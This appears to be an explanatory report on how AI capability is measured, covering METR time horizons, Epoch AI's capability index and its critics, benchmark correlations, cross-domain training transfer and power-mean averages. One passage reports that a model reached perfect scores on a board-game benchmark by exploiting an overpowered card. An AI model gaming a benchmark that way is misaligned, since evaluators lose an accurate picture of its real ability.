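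To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that a viewer needs to see. Doubling the length of those parts lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video.

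Price was no better as a substitute for human time. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to how much the job paid. METR recommends reporting plain percentages in such cases.

Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time was also a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Similarly, agents did at least as well on the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index as on the shorter ones. Human time works well as a measure of difficulty in programming, but it therefore cannot yet serve as a single scale for all paid work.

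### Similar growth at different levels

Where horizons are meaningful, they separate how good a model is in a field from how fast it is improving there. In an invented example with three fields, field A starts with a horizon of 200 minutes, while B and C start at 2 minutes. The horizons in A and B double every four months, and the horizon in C doubles every 20 months, the rate METR estimated for self-driving.

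| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 200 minutes | 27 hours | 213 hours |
| Field B | 2 minutes | 16 minutes | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| Field C | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 4.6 minutes |

A developer could truthfully say that the model had improved in all three fields every year. Yet after two years, B's horizon is still a hundredth of A's, and C's has fallen from a hundredth of A's to less than a two-thousandth. B takes about 27 months to reach the horizon A started with. An office that wants at least an even chance of success on one-hour tasks could hand them to the model from the beginning in field A, but would have to wait about 20 months in field B and about eight years in field C.

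METR's comparison looked most like fields A and B, with steady growth in both and a large gap between them. This supports the claim that capabilities rise together, at least in the fields METR could measure, but not the claim that they are becoming more even. A 50- or 100-fold gap in horizons can also make the difference in success rates seem larger than it is. With a β of 0.6, a model with a 200-minute horizon in field A and a 2-minute horizon in field B would complete about 86% of 25-minute tasks in A and about 10% in B. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

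## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Saturation limits other benchmarks just as it limits METR's task suites. Very hard tests have the opposite problem, because a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, as Epoch AI points out. Models pass quickly through the range between these extremes. Researchers then move on to harder tests, so a new model may have been tested on hardly any of the same benchmarks as one from three years earlier.

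*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) collects scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It has 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or about a fifth. Averaging the available scores would favor models tested only on easy benchmarks. The paper's method, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), instead estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together.

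### Item response theory and the ECI formula

The method comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that examiners use to compare people who answered different questions. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. A common extension also gives each question a slope, which measures how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

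The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question, and uses the model's percentage score in place of the chance of a right answer:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope. A high value means that its questions are similar in difficulty, so models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a narrow range of capability.
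- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the same S-shaped curve that METR and the ADeLe researchers use.

Suppose the slope α is 1. A model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(−1) is 0.27. A model that scores 88% is two units above it, because σ(2) is 0.88. Rising from 27% to 88% therefore takes three units of capability. The first unit adds 23 percentage points, from 27% to 50%, but a fourth would add only seven, from 88% to 95%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the same rise from 27% to 88% would take one and a half units.

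### How overlapping results link old and new tests

An invented example shows how the formula compares models that never took the same test. It has two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0.

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the new benchmark, which puts it one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Model C scores 73% on the new benchmark, which puts it one unit above the difficulty, so its capability is 4. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table. Model C should score about 98% on the old benchmark, and Model A about 5% on the new one.

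The estimate of Model C's capability depends on Model B's score on the new benchmark. If a badly written prompt had cut B's score from 27% to 12%, the estimated difficulty of the new benchmark would be 4 and C's estimated capability would be 5, even though C's own score had not changed. Real fits must use many linking models at once because the slopes are also unknown. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program then adjusts them all to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They leave out models with fewer than four benchmark scores.

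Epoch AI published data for three mathematics tests that show how the tests are linked. GSM8K contains school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains contest problems, and FrontierMath contains problems up to research level. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) values come from the 2025 fit.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 11% | no score | no score |
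| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | no score |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.1 | no score | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 149.6 | no score | 91% | 27% |

No model in these data has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, so the contest problems have to link them. Only five models have scores on both GSM8K and the contest problems. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the contest problems. These scores are near the flat ends of both curves, where models with very different capabilities get almost the same score. This link between easy and hard mathematics is therefore weak, though the index's other benchmarks provide more links.

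### Fixing the scale

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the zero or unit of the capability scale, so researchers have to choose them, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each prediction unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope.

Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The public index instead sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium reasoning setting, at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. One unit on the original scale is therefore about 24 ECI points.

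The zero point of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary, so GPT-5's 15% higher score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not mean it is 15% more capable. Epoch AI also refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if that model has not been retested.

### Scores in 2026

The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview, up from 39 in the 2025 data. In August 2026 Epoch AI listed these scores, among others. They predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

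| Model | Released | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4 to 170.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 158.2 to 169.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 158.3 | 154.6 to 165.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 152.5 to 163.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 149.0 to 159.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147.3 to 156.3 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | November 2024 | 129.3 | 127.0 to 133.3 |

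The top two models are effectively tied. Both are clearly ahead of GPT-5, whose interval lies entirely below theirs. The order of the models in between is less certain.

For the leading models, the intervals extend about three times as far above the estimate as below it. Saturation is a likely reason. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a 2026 LessWrong post, illustrates the effect with a toy model in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4.

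### What the index can do

A common scale allows comparisons across years. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. No single benchmark could have covered that whole period and still separated the leading models.

The index also predicts individual results fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability, difficulty and slope together accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on benchmarks with more than 25. The index was fitted to these same scores, so this is an easier test than ADeLe's predictions on new tasks.

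Time horizons offer a better check, because they are not among the index's inputs. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of METR's horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation. The median for individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The fitted relationship was:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

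For GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60 on the original scale, this gives about 4 minutes, which matches METR's figure. For GPT-5 it gives about 3 hours, somewhat more than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR measured.

### What a single number discards

Two models can have the same ECI and different strengths. In the 2025 data, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning and o3-mini at medium effort both had an ECI of 138.6, but Opus scored 40% on the contest mathematics problems and o3-mini 64%. Models that tie on the index can also differ on real work, as Hong found for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

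The index can rise even when a score on one benchmark falls. If two benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, a model that scores 50% on both gets the same capability estimate as one that scores 73% and 27%, because 50% is the best single prediction for both models. A successor that scores 90% and 40% would gain about 0.6 units over either model, despite scoring ten points lower than the first on one test. A higher ECI therefore doesn't show that a model is better on every benchmark, or how low its lowest score is.

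The gaps between a model's predicted and actual scores show some of the strengths and weaknesses that a single number hides. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. On GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photo was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues interpret these results as weak evidence that Anthropic trains more for code and Google more for images. Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

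The published Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also gives each model a single score for all its settings. According to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a 2026 post describing an alternative version, Epoch AI takes each model's best score on each benchmark, so GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.6 at both low and very high effort. A customer who pays for the cheaper, low-effort setting may get weaker performance than the index suggests.

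Epoch AI acknowledges several other limitations:

- Highly specialized models may receive a low ECI despite being very good in their own field.
- Developers may report only flattering results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards.
- Developers can train for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models are behind.
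- The benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and cover only a small part of economically useful work.
- A benchmark split into two similar halves would get double the weight, even though nobody had added a question.

Ho and colleagues checked whether training for tests inflated the results. They estimated models' capabilities from recent benchmarks that leading developers report, and separately from recent benchmarks that those developers don't report. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, which is less than three months of progress at the average rate they found. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

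### Lewis's argument about units

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has dependable units. An increase of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any starting temperature. Without units like that, a measure can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, or whether progress is speeding up.

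For the ECI, Lewis traces the size of each unit to the assumed curve. The logistic function makes a rise from 88% to 95% worth as much as one from 27% to 50%. If capability rose in a straight line with the score instead, the same gains would have quite different sizes:

| Gain on a benchmark | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.3 |

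The data don't show which curve is right. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the logistic curve, accounting for 86.8% of the variation compared with 86.4%. On their scale, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many users had found the earlier jump more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change less noticeable, or that data on the older models were too sparse. Lewis's explanation is that the scale's intervals never measured impressiveness.

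Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since replacing every ECI value with the model's rank gives nearly the same picture (a correlation of about 0.97). The larger worry is that people design and choose benchmarks to separate current models. If progress slowed while new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, scores on them could keep climbing as fast as before. The slopes are meant to correct for this, but they can only do so if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, shifted or stretched. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should share one shape. If each test could have its own rising curve, the data would determine only the order of the models.

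Lewis applies this to 2024, when the index began to rise faster. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived that year, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the work those models do best. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from a change in what the index measures. Lewis calls the case far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if progress really had accelerated and the formula had handled the steeper tests correctly.

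### One picture on two axes

METR's time horizons also grew faster from 2024, but Lewis doubts that this independently confirms the acceleration. METR's formula has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. METR's suite also combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and Lewis argues that the longer tasks separate models more sharply. If so, steady progress would seem to speed up when models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones, which the best models did at about the time of the acceleration.

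The similar formulas also explain why the two charts look so different. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A model series that gains 5 points every few months makes a straight line on the ECI chart and an exponential curve on METR's:

| ECI | 130 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative time horizon | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

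Recent models fit this rule. Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.9 ECI points above Opus 4.5, which predicts a time horizon 2.3 times as long. METR estimated 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, a ratio of 2.5, although the estimate for Opus 4.6 has a very wide margin of error.

How large an advance appears depends heavily on the axis used. Measured in minutes of human task time, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the step from no AI at all to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd as a description of capability. On the ECI, the same step is less than a third of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Lewis suggests that the exponential trend in minutes may have more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them.

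### Rankings and rates of progress

Lewis's argument does not undermine broad rankings. Stretching or compressing a scale never changes the order of the points on it, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 is wide enough to remain under any reasonable choice of curve. Rankings of models with close scores are less reliable, because they also depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. A developer can fairly cite the index to show that a new model does better than an old one across many tests.

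Claims about the speed of progress need more care. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, or about 13 ECI points. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the index 100 times, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that the trend does not depend on a few benchmarks. It does not answer Lewis's objection, because every refit used the same curve and drew on the same pool of benchmarks.

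The evidence for acceleration is weaker still. Ho and colleagues found that growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024, a factor of 1.95, just short of their threshold of a twofold increase. In simulations with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Epoch AI appears not to have published a formal reply to Lewis. In its guide to the index, Epoch already concedes that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points, but maintains that changes in the slope of the trend indicate faster or slower progress. Lewis rejects this claim. One commenter on the full version of Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics agrees with it. Another pointed out that early temperature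 scales were also inconsistent with one another, and that scientists in such cases judge a measure by whether it predicts the outcomes they need.

A more direct test of the 2024 acceleration would be to score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release. If the acceleration disappeared, Lewis's explanation would look much stronger. But Lewis did not refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks, and warns that the data are so sparse that removing some could hide a real acceleration as well as a false one.

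## Why benchmark scores rise together

A single index such as the ECI works only because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If all the benchmarks draw on the same ability, better scores also suggest better performance on tasks nobody has tested. But scores could also rise together because developers work on many skills at once, in which case the improvement may be limited to those skills.

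### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured how closely benchmarks agree using rank correlations, which are 1 if two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median over all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Tests of different skills therefore rank models almost as consistently as tests of the same skill. Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations can be far off.

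Test scores correlate more strongly across models than across people. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), found an average correlation of 0.73 between 12 tests taken by 591 models, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Part of the difference may come from the length of the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and longer tests give less noisy scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than those in a human intelligence test. Nine of the 12 used questions from a single exam, MMLU, and none involved spatial skills.

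### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes many correlated scores with a few numbers. It usually works as follows:

1. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have the same average and spread.
2. Find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
3. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first component. This is the second component, and so on.

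If k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component accounts for this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The share of variance explained by the first principal component depends on the number of benchmarks. With two benchmarks, it is 90% if their correlation is 0.8 and 50% if they are unrelated, so a share of half would not show that they are related. With 30 unrelated benchmarks, it would be about 3%, apart from chance patterns in the data, so a share of half would be a strong result.

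Epoch AI found that the share was about half, which by the formula corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.5, well below the median of 0.73. The PCA used only benchmarks created since 2023, and the shorter period may have lowered the correlations. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which could make the data look more regular than they are.

The second component is much weaker. Researchers use parallel analysis to check whether a component could be due to chance, by running the same analysis on random numbers and comparing the sizes. Epoch AI's second component was borderline, and the later ones looked like noise. The second component gives positive weight to agentic tests, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, so Epoch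 AI named it "Claudiness". The five with the lowest values all came from OpenAI, so the component could equally describe what sets OpenAI's models apart.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later found a similar pattern when it compared Claude models' general ECI with versions of the index for software and mathematics. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Most generations of Claude did better on software than their general ECI predicted, and worse on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7 it was less than one point, well within the margin of error of the general index. The software and mathematics versions can also be noisy, since Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* requires only two benchmarks in a field.

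### How release dates can create a correlation

Newer models are better at most things, so two skills can correlate strongly even if neither has any effect on the other. Suppose that each of two skills is the sum of a trend, which depends only on a model's release date, and noise:

- skill 1 = trend + noise 1
- skill 2 = trend + noise 2

The trend has a variance of 4 across the models tested. Each noise term has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to everything else. The two skills share only the trend, so their covariance is 4. Each skill has a total variance of 5, so the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Among models released on the same date, the trend is constant and the correlation is 0. Halving the spread of release dates would cut the trend's variance from 4 to 1, and the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5.

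Epoch AI warns that the wide range of models in its data can raise the correlations it finds. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* gives time horizons and FrontierMath as an example of a pair with a high overall correlation on which current models still differ.

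Researchers can control for date by fitting a trend to each benchmark and subtracting it, so that each score becomes the model's distance above or below the trend for its date. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 19 models on five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, counting one model at two effort settings as two configurations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, controlled instead for size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

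| Study | Control | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | release date | first component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | release date | largest factor's share among three | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | model size | average correlation between 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Controlling for date removes the whole correlation in the invented example, but a large part of the correlation remained each time this was done with real data. Models that score higher than expected for their date on one benchmark therefore tend to do so on others too.

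The size of the correction is much less certain. Zhu's 14.9-point drop has a 95% interval from a 32.7-point drop to a 5.3-point rise. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, which removes near-duplicates but not the similarities between models from one developer, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu also controlled for training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, on the 58 configurations for which it was known. Controlling for both date and compute lowered the share by 9.3 points, compared with 16.5 for date alone, probably because later models also tend to be larger, so the two controls overlap.

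Subtracting the trend can also remove too much. If one general ability improved every year and raised all the scores, this would remove the effect of that improvement too. So the skills could still be related even if their correlation disappears, though a correlation that remains is evidence of a link among models of the same period.

Krakauer also calculated the first component's share for separate periods. It was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for four released from September 2024 on, after the first reasoning models appeared. Krakauer suggests that models were starting to specialize, but acknowledges that four models are far too few to show this. With four models and four benchmarks, unrelated scores would typically produce a first component share of roughly 60%.

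Krakauer also found that after subtracting the first component, most of the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. The negative average is partly a result of arithmetic. The first component was close to a plain average, and deviations from an average must add up to zero, which with five benchmarks forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The average therefore doesn't by itself show that doing better on one test means doing worse on another. It is more informative that hard mathematics and science questions stayed positively related to each other, as did school mathematics and coding.

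### One factor, three or four

Factor analysis is similar to PCA but separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. Studies that apply it to language models have produced different estimates of how many abilities explain the scores.

Ilić and Gignac's final model had a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. They had expected four abilities, based on human intelligence theory, but that model did not fit the data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

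*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in 29 models' results on 27 tasks: comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling, which is the ability to predict the next piece of a text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modeling, which would be hard to explain with one ability. However, the sample was small, and the three-factor model fitted poorly, with a fit index of 0.70 when researchers usually want at least 0.90. The language models also date from January 2023 or earlier, when many had no instruction training.

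Kearns suspected that the general factor in such studies mostly reflects model size. A standard factor analysis of the thesis data gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns's own model, which includes size and an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, gave two large factors of 41% and 36% and a smaller one of 14%. A version with the S-shaped relationship but no size term gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so separating size from ability does not explain the split. In Zhu's data, a similar rescaling instead made the largest factor more dominant.

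A 2026 Bayesian version of the ECI has four dimensions: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It includes human results, and no single scale could fit both people and models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. Four dimensions predicted held-out scores better than one did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available. Without extra assumptions about which people and models should do better, repeated runs of the program found different dimensions.

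The ADeLe Team argues that such disagreements are to be expected. Factor analysis needs a stable population, and AI models change every few months. It also needs varied tests, and Epoch AI's were mostly about reasoning and mathematics. Finally, it can only find abilities on which the test-takers differ. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, creates no differences between scores and cannot appear as a factor. Long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, is a likely example. Adding people to the data can expose such abilities, which may be why the Bayesian version needed more dimensions.

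Models can have only one to three abilities and still have jagged capabilities, although the ADeLe Team considers these claims inconsistent. A single factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how one model's skills compare with a person's. Suppose every new model were a little better than the last at both chemistry and counting objects, but all of them were far better than people at chemistry and far worse at counting. One factor would fit the scores perfectly, and every model would still be jagged.

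The number of factors found also depends on the method used to count them. Zhu used parallel analysis and found only one factor, even after controlling for date. But when Zhu hid each of four work-related benchmarks, including GDPval, and predicted its scores from the other 11, three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a simple average. With prediction methods that fitted less well, the average did better. A single index therefore captures most of the differences between models on these tests, but probably not all of them.

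### The deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strong first component.

- Deep: one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and when they do, the model gets better at everything.
- Contingent: models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for all of them.

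AI systems have been both narrow and broad. AlphaGo could play Go and nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialized systems on one language task after another.

A rich developer's new model may beat a small competitor's on every test because it has more of one general ability, or because the developer could afford good training data in every field. Benchmark scores look much the same under either explanation, and controlling for release date doesn't show which is right.

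An intermediate possibility is that benchmark scores may correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of many small skills. Krakauer recalls that Godfrey Thomson made this argument about tests of human intelligence in 1916. Suppose two tests each depend equally on ten unrelated skills and have six of those skills in common. Their scores will correlate at 0.6 even though no general ability exists. Improving a shared skill would raise both scores, while improving any other skill would raise only one.

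The explanations predict different results in some situations:

| Situation | Deep | Contingent |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model in one field only | other fields improve too | other fields hardly change |
| Researchers write a test unlike anything in the training data | scores follow the general index | scores follow it weakly or not at all |
| A developer neglects one field | the field keeps up with the rest | the field falls behind |

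Claude's profile is relevant to the last row. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if one general ability were enough. But training on that material might also improve many other skills.

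Epoch AI suggests testing the second row with an unusual benchmark that models could not have seen. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models improve with practice by having them play an obscure board game repeatedly and take notes. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little sign of learning, which suggests that this ability had not risen along with the others. By October, according to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had perfect scores on more than half its attempts, but it got them by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Without the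 ban, a jump in the score could have been mistaken for a jump in general ability.

### Training in one field and testing in another

Training experiments give more direct evidence because researchers choose what the model learns. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. The researchers then test the model in fields it was not trained on.

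Training a model on mathematics often improves its results in other fields. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it improved results in coding, database queries and general reasoning, where the gain was largest at 25.9 points. Training in those fields had little effect on mathematics results or made them slightly worse. These figures are changes in a statistically guaranteed minimum accuracy, so the changes in actual accuracy may have been different.

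In other experiments, training in one domain raises scores in some domains and lowers them in others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made models worse at coding. If one ability determined every score, training that improved mathematics should not have lowered coding scores.

Transfer also depends on the field being tested. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, coding and science after training in other fields, but improved little at logic, simulation and work with tables unless the training included them. The researchers attribute this difference to the models' initial training on large collections of text, which included a great deal of mathematics, code and science. They argue that reinforcement learning in any field helps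 bring out that knowledge. On this view, what looks like transfer depends on earlier training in the same field, which fits the contingent explanation better than the deep one.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) has results that fit this account. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did, but the reverse did not hold. On open-ended tasks, training with a program that checks answers soon stopped helping, whatever the requests were. To keep improving on these tasks, models needed the scoring model, and they gained more when the training requests were more open-ended. This matters for breadth because many benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, while much paid work is open-ended.

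Some apparent transfer may only be practice at taking tests. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model trained on games did not get good at the games, but it improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a set of cognitive puzzles. The researchers suggest that it learned to work within constraints, which is useful in all three. But the training also rewarded correct formatting, which the model learned early, so part of the gain could have come from that.

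Differences in how much models have practiced for a test can also hide an ability they share. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gave every model some practice on a benchmark before scoring it. The model rankings from two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, differed before the practice and agreed much more closely afterward. Ordinary correlations may therefore understate how much closely related tests have in common.

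Together, the experiments fit an explanation based on overlapping skills better than the pure form of either of Epoch AI's explanations. Training in one field usually affects some others, but the effect is uneven and sometimes negative. The experiments are still weak evidence about the leading models. *REASONING GYM* tested transfer on a model with 3 billion parameters, and *Where and What to Reward?* used models with 3 to 8 billion and did not cover long agentic tasks. Training might transfer more between fields in larger models.

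Even if transfer is limited, developers can keep raising scores in every field by training on all of them at once. In the 2025 cross-domain study, training on a mixture of all the fields worked at least as well as training on one. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit to this strategy. But under the contingent explanation, each gain costs money, so broad improvement would last only as long as developers kept paying for it.

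## How averages hide weak areas

A developer that trains a model in every field at once can raise its average score, but the average does not reveal whether the weakest field improved. In the earlier five-task example, Model A scored 60 on every task, while Model B scored 90, 95, 90, 55 and 30. Model B leads on the ordinary (arithmetic) average. Other averages give more weight to low scores:

| Type of average | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
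|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60 | 72 | B |
| Geometric | 60 | 66 | B |
| Harmonic | 60 | 59 | A |
| Minimum | 60 | 30 | A |

The geometric mean of five scores is the fifth root of their product. The harmonic mean is five divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Model A's average is 60 whichever average is used because all its scores are equal, and which model ranks higher depends on the choice of average.

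### Power means

All four averages come from one formula, the power mean:

M(p) = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p controls how far strong scores can make up for weak ones. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls without limit. Model B loses its lead when p drops to about −0.9.

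The exponent also determines how much improving a weak area raises the average. When p is 1, a one-point gain on any task raises B's average by the same amount. With the geometric mean, a small gain on task 5, where B scores 30, raises the average three times as much as the same gain on task 1, where B scores 90. With the harmonic mean, it raises the average nine times as much.

### Fourati's coherence score

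*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies power means to the ten area scores that Hendrycks and colleagues averaged into an AGI score. Fourati objects that an arithmetic mean lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory, whereas in people a serious weakness in one ability tends to hold back the others. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p), the power mean with exponent p, over all p from −1 to 1.

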